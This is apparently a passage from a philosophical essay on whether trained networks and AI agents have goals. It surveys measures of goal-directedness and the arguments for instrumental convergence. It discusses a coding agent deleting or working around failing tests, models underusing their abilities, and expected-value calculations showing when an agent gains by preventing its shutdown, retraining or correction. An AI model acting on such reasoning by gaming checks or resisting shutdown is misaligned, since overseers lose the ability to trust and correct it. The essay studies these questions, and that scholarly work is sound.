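To find S, we record the system's starting distance from the goal and the length of its path there on each run. We then plot path length against starting distance, and S is the slope of the best-fitting line. A system that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1, so Q is 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds 2.5 metres to the path, S is 2.5 and Q is 0.4.

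Lee and McShea applied both measures to *E. coli* swimming in a narrow channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily from one end to the other. The cells could not digest the chemical, so they gained nothing by reaching it. Through most of the channel P was about 0.04, so only about 52 of every 100 half-second moves went toward the higher concentration. Q was 0.71 for one arbitrary finishing line and 0.50 for another. The Q values include only cells that reached the line during filming, which favours short paths.

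Their human subject searched 40 times for a hidden source of heat by moving one finger over a metal plate, only along the lines of a grid. P ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to about 12 grid units, and was significantly higher within about four units of the source, where the subject could feel the heat. Q was only 0.18.

The person thus scored higher than the bacterium on goal persistence and lower on plasticity. Lee and McShea conclude that the two properties are partly independent and that both come in degrees. But they also warn against comparing the two species because the set-ups were so different, and that difference weakens the case for independence too. Their thought experiment is better evidence for independence. In it, one person zigzags towards a goal, getting slightly closer with nearly every step, and so has high persistence but takes a very long path. Another drifts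 about at random but occasionally makes a long dash straight for the goal.

The measures do not determine whether a system has a goal, and Lee and McShea set no threshold. A marble in a bowl of thick syrup would go straight to the bottom and score 1 on both, well above the bacterium and the person.

The experimenter also has to know what the goal is before counting. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to the right and jumps over a coin halfway. If its goal was the far end, all 100 steps were good and P is 1. If its goal was the coin, the first 50 steps were good and the last 50 bad, so P is 0. With the coin at the far end, as in training, P is 1 for both goals. We can therefore use P to compare goals we have already thought of, but we would need a different method to search for unknown ones, such as fitting a utility function to the agent's choices.

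### What training corrects and what the network corrects

In machine learning, the training process and the trained network might each correct errors, and people often confuse the two.

Gradient descent is a very pure form of error correction. In the earlier network with a single parameter s, whose best value is 3, each step at a learning rate of 0.05 removes 40% of the remaining distance. If someone changes s to 10 during training, the next two steps bring it to 7.2 and then 5.52, and it keeps approaching 3, as it would from any other starting value. With a learning rate of 0.3, s goes from 1 to 5.8 and then to −0.92, swinging more widely around 3 with each step, like the patient's hand.

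People often picture gradient descent as a ball rolling downhill. Both follow the slope at the point they have reached, and both can come to rest in a shallow dip far above the lowest point. But the training program measures the error, calculates a correction and applies it, so it has a closed path of signals that the ball lacks. Changing one sign in the code would make it climb instead. On the feedback-control account, the case for attributing a goal to gradient descent, namely a low loss, is therefore stronger than the case for attributing one to the ball, and someone can deny that the ball has a goal without denying that training has one.

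This goal belongs to the training process, which consists of the network, the program, the data and the loss. Once training stops, nothing corrects changes to the parameters, so if someone changes s to 10 in the finished network, it stays at 10.

*Embers of autoregression* shows how easily the goal of training can be confused with a goal of the trained model. It recommends what it calls a teleological approach to language models, which uses the problem they were trained to solve, such as predicting the next word, to form hypotheses about their abilities and biases. The paper compares this to explaining animals' traits by what they are adapted for, and warns that such explanations can mislead. The approach is a reasonable way to form hypotheses, but predicting the next word is the goal towards which training corrected the network. When the finished model answers a question, it isn't told which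 word should have come next, so it has no such error to correct.

A trained network may still correct errors of other kinds, depending on how people use it. An image classifier runs once, gives its label and stops. If it labels a panda a gibbon, no signal returns to the network to correct the error, just as nothing can modify the snake's strike once it has begun.

A policy acting in a loop, by contrast, can correct errors. If we move the mouse back three squares, the network receives a new picture and chooses its next move from there. The network's parameters are fixed, but so is the wiring of a thermostat, which still corrects the temperature. Feedback control depends on each output changing the next input and on the network responding to that change in a way that reduces the error.

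Reaching the goal does not prove that a network is correcting its course. A network trained in only one maze might learn a list of 12 moves and repeat them without using the picture. It would always reach the cheese from its usual starting square, but it would walk into a wall if we started it one square to the left. To tell it apart from a network that corrects its course, we have to disturb both.

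When a language model picks a single word, it is in much the same position as the classifier. When it writes a long answer, each word becomes part of its next input, so the loop is closed even if the model has no tools. It can make a mistake in one line of a calculation, detect it two lines later and redo the line. The feedback-control account therefore gives a different result for the same network depending on whether we consider one step or many.

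### Agents that try again

Developers now commonly run language models in loops, as agents. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes these agents as systems that combine perception, reasoning and action, break goals into smaller ones, use tools and evaluate their own work. A coding agent, for example, changes a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. This appears to be negative feedback, with the failed tests as the error.

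But an agent can succeed by retrying without correcting its errors. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success regardless of what happened before, the agent has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. We could use Lee and McShea's formula to tell the difference, counting a retry as a good move if it passes more tests than the attempt before it. To estimate R, we could run the same agent with every error message replaced by the word "failed". Suppose 80 of 100 retries are good with the real messages and 70 of 100 without them. P is then (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.33. Most of the improvement would have happened anyway, but some of it depends on what the agent learns from the messages.

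Barandiaran and Rama require that an action end in a way that makes sense, so how an agent stops is also informative. An agent meets this requirement if it stops once the tests pass, or if it tries several different approaches and then reports that the task is impossible. It does not if it stops because it has used up its 20 attempts, since that limit has nothing to do with the task.

It is not always clear which system has the goal. In some designs, a short program written by the developers runs the tests and calls the model again whenever one fails. The model may then make only a single attempt each time, while the program supplies the persistence, so the goal belongs to the two together. In other designs, the model itself starts the tests and chooses how to respond to the results, so more of the correction happens inside the network. Even then, the target usually comes from the user's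 instructions, and the goal may last only as long as the task. If the instructions change, the same network will correct its errors towards a different target, as a thermostat does when someone turns the dial.

The target is also defined by what the loop measures. Someone who holds a lighter under a thermostat can make it switch off the heating in a freezing room. A coding agent that deletes a failing test removes the error signal in a similar way, except that the agent itself does the tampering. If it does this reliably, and finds another way when the test file is locked, then on the feedback-control account its goal is to have no failing tests, whatever its user wanted. An attempt to switch the agent off could also count as a disturbance, but the agent could compensate only if it detected the attempt and could act on it.

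In *Agency and Intentionality*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2025) argues that nature cannot prepare organisms for every situation, so some of them work as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how to pursue them in the current situation and monitor how well they are doing. In *The Evolution of Agency*, he distinguishes four types of agency, each found in a later group of our ancestors. Early vertebrates had goal-directed agency, early mammals intentional agency and early apes rational agency, while early humans could also act as agents together. Lee and McShea, by contrast, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

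Tomasello (2025) suggests in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* that people who want to make AI more human-like could learn from this sequence, in which coordination through language comes last. Developers of language-model agents have worked in roughly the opposite order, first training a network on the products of human language and only later putting it in a loop where it acts and receives feedback. We can assume that an animal that can talk about its plans also has the older ability to monitor its own actions. But a language model can describe a plan fluently whether or not it monitors anything. To find out whether it does, we would have to undo one of its steps without telling it and see whether it fixes the problem.

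## Whether goals in trained networks can be measured or are only ascribed

On each of the three accounts, whether a system has a goal depends on a fact about the system: its history, how it maintains itself, or how it corrects errors. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it depends on whether we can predict the system well by supposing that it has one. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he calls something an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour.

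Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it probably believes and wants, and predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. Dung's verdict on the chess engine rests on this kind of prediction. An opponent could in theory predict the engine's moves by tracing the currents in its chips or reading its code, but it is much quicker to assume that the engine wants to win and knows the rules.

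In Dennett's view, this does not make goals an illusion of limited minds. Martians who could calculate where every atom in our bodies will go next would have no use for our beliefs and desires. *The intentional stance*, a page of university course notes, reports his argument that they would miss objective patterns in our behaviour that are visible only from the stance. Similarly, someone could calculate each move of the maze network from its 3.5 million numbers without mentioning corners, but they would need a new calculation for every starting square to find out that the mouse nearly always ends up in the same corner.

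The stance also works on a thermostat, which we can say wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is colder. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, in which a goal must explain a range of behaviour that has no single mechanism of its own. An animal passes because it looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and "it wants food" covers all of this behaviour, while no single mechanism covers all of it and nothing else. A thermostat fails because one switch explains everything it does. The CoinRun agents may be closer to the thermostat, because "moves right and jumps over obstacles" predicts about as much as "wants to reach the end".

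### Fact, bias or heuristic

Okasha considers whether talk of goals in biology states objective facts, reflects an anthropomorphic bias, or is a useful heuristic. Each view seems right for some cases.

When *Portia* spiders seem to have goals, the impression comes from the observer's bias. Experiments show that a hunting spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision, though it seems to have a plan when it scans the ground and then makes a long detour, losing sight of its prey on the way. Scrub jays are a better candidate for actually having goals. They hide food, and wait if another bird is watching, which some researchers think only beliefs and desires can explain. Okasha tentatively accepts that some animals have goals in this sense, since humans do and we share ancestors with them.

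Evolutionary biologists often use the heuristic of treating an organism as if it had goals. They say that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because it wants the queen's offspring reared instead. No bee has such a thought, but the description is useful because nearly all of a bee's traits contribute to the same end. Okasha calls this unity of purpose. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke loses this unity. It still forages, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip. This helps the parasite, which needs a sheep to eat the ant.

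Like the infected ant, a network may lack unity of purpose. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a language model to be Alice half the time and Bob the other half, and nobody could have predicted its behavior well by ascribing a single goal to it.

For Dennett, asking whether the spider really plans is just asking whether it helps to suppose so. Okasha allows that there may be no sharp line between real and apparent goals, but thinks the spider clearly falls on one side. On either view, assuming that the spider had a plan would presumably have predicted its behavior well until somebody put horizontal lines in the wrong place.

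### A score for the mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a possible goal and write it as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.
2. Work out how an agent with that goal would behave at every level of competence. At each level, assume the most random behaviour that achieves that much utility, so as not to assume anything else about the agent.
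3. Find the level that best predicts what the system actually does, and record how much better its predictions are than random guesses.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, equally often. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. An agent with this goal moves towards the cheese with probability

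e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β is its competence. When β is 0, this is 0.5, and as β grows it approaches 1. The best fit to our mouse is 0.8, which needs a β of about 0.69. We now take the average logarithm of the probability we gave to the move the mouse made, and subtract the logarithm of a fifty-fifty guess:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

If we had predicted a 99% chance of moving towards the cheese, the score would have been −0.24, because a fifth of the mouse's moves would have gone against a near-certain prediction. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since we can use the cheese to predict its moves equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this can put a minus sign in front of that score.

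Like Lee and McShea's measure of goal persistence, the score can't distinguish two goals that always coincide. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 both for getting cheese and for reaching the left end. If the cheese is on either side equally often, the same mouse scores 0 for getting cheese and still 0.69 for reaching the left end.

A computer can also search for the utility function that best predicts what an agent does. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a small windy grid with a cliff, where an agent had to reach a target area. When they enlarged the target, the best possible agent scored lower on goal-directedness toward it, because more policies would reach it without really aiming at it. But the search still found a utility function with a high score, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, and a narrower goal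 predicted this better than the goal of reaching any part of it.

The search needs limits because any fixed policy gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Scoring a language model for the goal of writing the text it writes, for example, would be pointless. Researchers have to choose which outcomes to consider, and they may leave out the one that matters. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is no goal.

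They also prove that the score can't reliably separate means from ends. If an agent can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer one. For example, an agent that wanted money only to rent a server, and had no other way to get one, would score at least as high for having money as for having the server. The frog example raises the same problem, because the frog gets fed by catching the insect.

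### Ability and willingness

An agent that performs badly may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

so an agent gets 1 if it does as well as it can, even if that is not very well.

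The tests use a simulated set of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two of them. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about a tenth. The researchers separately tested how well the model can measure by asking it to estimate the height of a single block. They calculated how high a tower it should manage with errors of that size. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring ability should get it to 17 cm and it averages 16.5, it has gained 1.5 cm of the expected 2 cm over random choice, so its score is 0.75.

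In a second task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with a passage from Wikipedia. The last task added measuring to all of this.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities, particularly when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. The length of text the models had to keep track of did not explain the drop.

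The ranking of the models was much the same across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not just the tasks. It also differed from a ranking by performance. GPT-4o, for example, was almost perfect at building a given set of towers, but was no better than other models when it had to plan the towers as well, and so got a lower score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still fell short of what its abilities allowed.

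It is less clear that these models were unwilling. Developers also train models to be brief and to finish promptly, so a model that measures once may be pursuing a different goal, as Everitt and colleagues point out. The method also assumes that a model does its best on the small tasks. If it doesn't, the researchers will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. The tests date from March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, because these kept inventing the environment's replies. The results therefore tell us little about how hard current agents try, but the method could be used on any of them.

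### Maps that the model may or may not use

A model may also fail because it represents its surroundings inaccurately. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model had to move to a goal square in grids given as text.

The model did worse in larger and more crowded grids, but equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues guess that it had learned from games that keys are worth having. If so, it resembles the agents that collected useless keys in the chest game, although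 nobody had rewarded this model for opening chests.

The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. Their best type of probe correctly identified about 70% of the squares in a grid, and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the map the probe recovered. So perhaps many of the wrong moves were sensible steps toward the goal's position in the model's internal map.

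This is close to Dennett's method of predicting a system from its beliefs as well as its desires, but the evidence is not strong. Two of the four directions often lead towards a goal, so chance alone would produce many such matches. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to fit one of them.

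They also replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a run in which the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. A probe can find information that a network never uses, and these experiments don't rule out that this happened here.

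### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward, without a built-in model of what its moves would do.

The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it started, the arrows came to match its later moves more closely, apparently because it used the time to improve its plan. In some levels, the arrows first marked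 an impossible route and then changed to a longer one that worked.

To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never steps here" to its internal activity along the short route, and the pattern for a step in the right direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns of similar strength. Similar changes made it push a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

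This is much better evidence than a probe alone, because changing the plan changed the behaviour. But the agent still put every box on a target by a different route, and Bush and colleagues counted a change as successful only if it did. They found how the agent represents its route, but not what makes it prefer routes that end with the boxes on the targets. Finding a goal in Hubinger's sense would require changing that preference, so that the agent planned to put the boxes in, say, the corners.

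### Detecting goals in general

We could also test whether a policy resembles those that have goals, without looking for a particular goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, generate some policies at random and others by choosing a random reward and finding a policy that does well by it. They then train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. A policy's goal-directedness is the odds the classifier gives that it is the second kind, so a probability of 80% gives 0.8/0.2, or 4. In small artificial problems, the best clue was whether a policy ever chose to stay where it was, which the random ones did more often.

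They tried something similar on the language model Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies on every token of a set of answers to mathematics problems, and others on only one random token per answer, as a stand-in for infrequent rewards. A classifier could distinguish the two groups by their internal activity, even after training on a different set of problems. But predicting one random token doesn't require looking ahead any more than predicting all of them does. On Butlin's view, neither kind of training produces a goal. The classifier seems to have detected how the copies were trained, which is not the same as detecting goals.

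### No cheese and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

If we remove the cheese from the mouse's maze, no strategy is better than any other, so wandering about is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' score is then zero whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score available, so every behaviour is equally directed at cheese. This objection is minor if the score measures evidence of a goal, because the mouse's behaviour in this maze provides none. But a mouse that searched every corner methodically would also score zero, although it may well be after cheese. Testing the mouse in mazes that sometimes contain cheese would solve this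 problem.

Suppose a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the utility function records only whether the mouse ends up in the hole, the score is again zero. If it also records how soon, a mouse that runs straight at the hole can score above zero. So whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends partly on how we formulate the problem.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. We can design an experiment to separate any two of these, but there will always be finer distinctions. The same is true of people, and we still find out a good deal about what they want. To predict behaviour, we need to separate only the goals that would make a difference in the situations we care about. Adding a second mouse creates a bigger practical problem, because each mouse's best move may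 then depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This problem is relevant to AI because many AI agents work with people or with other agents.

As part of their case against looking inside networks, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to separate a different pair of point clusters. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

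The experiment provides little evidence about large agents. Its small networks only sorted points, so on Butlin's view they had no goals to find. Goals are also hard to find in raw weights. A network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 does the same as one that multiplies by −1 and then by −6, though they have no weights in common. We could still find out what either does by giving it a few inputs. The Sokoban probes avoided this difficulty because they read the activity of a single agent while it played. Xu and Rivera compared copies of one model, which presumably still shared much of their internal layout. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build a general detector that reads goals from any network's weights, but not to think that a particular agent has no goals.

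A better argument is that a goal need not be wholly inside the agent. A mouse might look for something yellow and so be directed at cheese without representing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, which found activity in mouse brains that tracks how far the animal has got through a task. If mice can reach goals by tracking progress, researchers who look for a representation of the goal may find none, even in an animal that reaches the goal reliably.

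Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, are more hopeful about an objective measure. They propose classifying systems by how far into the past and future their internal models reach. Animals that anticipate the results of their actions are agents on this view, while the weather is not. The Sokoban agent might qualify, since its plan covers many moves. But we could classify it this way without knowing what it is aiming at.

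### What the scores are evidence of

MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives identical scores to two agents that behave identically, whatever their histories. An etiological theorist could therefore accept that the copied mouse scores the same as the original and still deny that the copy has the same goal. Xu and Rivera's classifier is the only one of these measures that tests for traces of training, and it tests for the type of training rather than what the training favoured.

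None of the measures can show whether a system has goals under the organizational account, because a cell and a network on a rented server could get the same score for moving towards a target.

The feedback-control account fares best. The block tasks include disturbances, and in another test by Everitt and colleagues, a tower collapses and the model can either rebuild it or give up. But like Lee and McShea's formulas, these tests start from a goal that the experimenter has chosen. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which also rates how steadily a system keeps to a goal. Its lowest level is for systems that merely react, and the next is for those that can restate a goal but are easy to redirect. Part of the test is whether a system resists adversarial redirection. This resistance is good against an attacker, but bad if the system also resists a user who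 has changed their mind.

The Sokoban experiments come closest to the inner representation that Okasha thinks would make goals objective, though what they found was a route.

None of these measures shows how much a goal matters to an agent compared with its other goals. Two agents could both score 1 on the block tasks even if one would drop the task as soon as its user asked and the other would try to prevent the interruption. To tell them apart, we would have to give them a reason to do something else.

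## What each account predicts about survival, resources and correction

To find out how much a goal matters to an agent, we can put the agent in a situation where the goal conflicts with something else. For example, someone may be about to switch it off, it may be able to take more resources than the task needs, or its user may have changed the task. But almost any reaction is easy to explain in hindsight. We could attribute resistance to shutdown to self-protection, and compliance to training. So we should work out what each account predicts before looking at any results.

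### What the three accounts predict

On the etiological account, we should expect a behaviour if training rewarded it, or rewarded something it reliably served. CoinRun agents dodge obstacles because hitting one ended the episode without a coin. Dodging protects the game character rather than the network, which still exists after the character dies, so it only looks like self-preservation. Training never rewarded a CoinRun agent for stopping someone from switching it off, so its history gives us no reason to expect it to try.

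The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an evolved alien, however strange in other ways, would probably have motives about food, injury, predators and offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

Other training histories support other predictions. Suppose a coding agent gets no reward if its server crashes halfway through a task, and it can prevent crashes by restarting a faulty process. Training will favour the restarts, and their function is then to keep the server running. Suppose the developers also reward the agent for doing what users tell it, and the two goals never conflict during training. As with the coin and the wall, the training history alone doesn't settle what the agent will do when a user tells it to shut the server down.

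On the organizational account, survival is the primary goal of any system with closure, meaning that its parts maintain one another. Such a system should protect itself even when it has no task, gather the resources it needs to maintain itself, and resist a correction only if the correction threatens its existence. The agent that translates documents to pay for its server comes closest to being such a system. If it works like a cell, it should stop translating as soon as other work pays for the server more reliably, and it should accept new instructions that don't affect its income.

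A chatbot does not meet the closure condition if its developer pays to run it. The account therefore makes no predictions about such a chatbot, and does not imply that it will let people switch it off.

The feedback-control account predicts that a system will compensate for disturbances to whatever it controls, as far as it can sense them and act on them. A thermostat turns up the heating when someone opens a window, but it does nothing to prevent being unplugged, because it has no sensor for the plug and no way to keep it in place. Once the thermostat is unplugged, the room gets colder, but the thermostat no longer detects the error. Feedback corrects errors after they appear, so it cannot reverse a shutdown that stops the feedback itself.

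The exception is a threat with a warning sign that the system already monitors. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, because battery charge is one of the things it controls. It also stops charging when the battery is full. The account therefore predicts that a system will make up a shortage, but not that it will hoard.

The prediction about correction depends on where the target is stored. If a language model takes its target from its latest instructions, it should accept new ones, as a thermostat accepts a new setting. But if training has fixed the target in the weights, the model may treat an instruction to do something else as a disturbance and compensate for it.

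### Why almost any goal might be a reason to survive

Alignment researchers worry most about a different prediction, which rests on an argument about means and ends. In a 2008 talk to AI researchers, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its designers were very careful. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explains that the robot doesn't need to be given a wish to live, because being turned off would stop it from playing chess. More space, time, matter and energy would help with almost any goal. And an agent that loves books should guard against any change that would make it want to burn them, because that outcome would be a disaster by its present standards.

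Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

An agent can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if it places no value on survival itself. Suppose it values finishing a task at 1 and leaving it unfinished at 0. There is a 0.3 chance that someone will switch it off first, and it can prevent this by taking an action that reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1. The expected value is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 if the agent does nothing and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if it prevents the shutdown, so preventing the shutdown is the better choice.

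In general, prevention pays when

pqV > c

where p is the chance of shutdown, q is the chance that prevention works, V is the value of finishing, and c is the cost. Small changes to the case can reverse the result.

| Case | Value of doing nothing | Value of trying to prevent shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The original case | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The chance of shutdown is only 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Prevention works a quarter of the time | 0.7 | 0.675 |
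| Another copy will finish the task anyway | 1 | 0.9 |
| The agent also counts disobedience as a loss of 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

The same calculation applies to resources. A second server that raised the chance of finishing from 0.7 to 0.75 would not be worth 0.1. The calculation also applies to retraining that would make the agent abandon the task.

Bostrom includes several of these qualifications. The argument for self-preservation applies only to goals that extend into the future. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with its goals carries on, so keeping its goals may matter more to it than survival. It may also have reason to change its goals, for example to convince others that it will keep a promise. And the drawbacks of gathering resources can outweigh the benefits. But Bostrom also warns that a modest goal does not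 guarantee modest behaviour. An agent whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check the count if it has no better use for them.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes one item on the list, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. That may be right about an agent that drifts from one goal to another. It is less reassuring about retraining, because the agent still has its old goal when the developers announce their plans, and the benefit to that goal of stopping them may outweigh the drawbacks.

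### Counting end states

The calculation assumes that we know what the agent wants. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what we can expect if we don't. Suppose an agent can either stop, and reach one end state, or continue, and choose among three others. If we have no idea which of the four it likes best, each is equally likely to be its favourite. In 3 cases out of 4, the agent can reach its favourite only by continuing.

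This assumes that the rewards are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the rewards of any two states gives an equally likely arrangement. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states, and the stopped state gets the 4 in only 6 of them.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Of all the ways to reassign a reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour avoiding a given end state as favour ending up in it. In the video game Pac-Man, an early death leads to a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them do not resemble the game's real scoring.

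How far ahead the agent looks makes a difference. Suppose that continuing first leads through a corridor, and that every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Let s be the reward in the stopped state, c the reward in the corridor, and M the highest reward among the three end states. With discount factor γ, continuing is better when

(1 − γ)c + γM > s

On average, c is 0.5 and M is 0.75. Since s is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that continuing is better is 0.5(1 − γ) + 0.75γ, or 0.5 + 0.25γ. For an agent that considers only the next step, γ is 0 and the chance is 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the chance is 0.725, and it approaches 0.75 as the agent gives more weight to the future.

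The theorems apply only to perfectly optimal behaviour in a world with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove, at the end of the paper, that such agents would acquire resources at other agents' expense. They also point out that designers usually try to choose a good reward, so some assignments of reward are more likely than others.

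A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement of optimality. It extends the reasoning to a wide range of decision procedures that we could aim at different outcomes by changing a setting, including any procedure whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes.

The link to training is weaker. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that trained policies will tend to seek power for most reward functions "insofar as" they optimize the reward they were trained on. But in the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, also from 2022, Turner argues that we shouldn't expect trained agents to pursue reward, and the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin did not optimize the reward they were trained on. To apply the theorems to a trained network, we would need to know something about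 the goals that training tends to produce, and we can't learn that by counting reward functions.

### What follows if goals are random, and if they are not

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, those desires are as likely to favour one act as the other, whatever the acts are.

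Turner's agent chooses again after it continues, so this doesn't contradict the result of 3 in 4. If a die picked one of the three end states, continuing would offer the average of three rewards instead of the best of them, and the odds would be even. More possible outcomes help an agent only if it will have some control over which one it gets.

When choices come in a sequence, Gallow finds a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one. It should take the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all nine others, which happens one time in ten if its desires are random. Gallow finds a similar bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and choose between two prizes later, or adopt new desires that will certainly pick the first prize. There are three possible outcomes: it keeps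 its desires and gets the first prize, keeps them and gets the second, or changes them and gets the first. If its desires for these outcomes are independent and equally spread, it will prefer one of the first two, and so keep its desires, in two cases out of three.

But a bias towards having more choices later can favour risking death. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1-in-6 chance of death and the same choice again if it survives. The bias favours roulette because the safe option leaves no later choices.

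Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring what an agent will do from what would help it achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. The loss of 0.25 for disobedience in the calculation above represents such scruples. An argument for catastrophe needs agents whose scruples are too weak to stop them from permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument that most agents would be like that.

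Thorstad also uses the counting argument to reach the opposite prediction, by replacing the single stopped state with nine harmless ones. The agent can move freely among these nine states but can never leave them, and in each it does something like counting sheep. If it has no way to combine the other three states, its favourite of the twelve is harmless in 9 cases out of 12, so by the same reasoning most agents will choose to count sheep. If that is true, the danger is easy to remove. It is more plausible, though, that any sensible agent would treat nine ways of counting sheep as much the same, which would make the number of states a poor guide to what agents want. That objection applies equally to the three states that made continuing look attractive.

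A related objection is that training does not shuffle an agent's values at random. Someone who helps an old woman across the street doesn't just happen to prefer helping her to robbing her. Thorstad expects language models to have learned enough about human morality to make the worst goals unlikely. For example, GPT-4o rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. This is weak evidence about what agents do, since MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model can behave well in conversation but badly as an agent. Still, we can't treat every rearrangement of an agent's values as equally likely just because we don't know what its values are.

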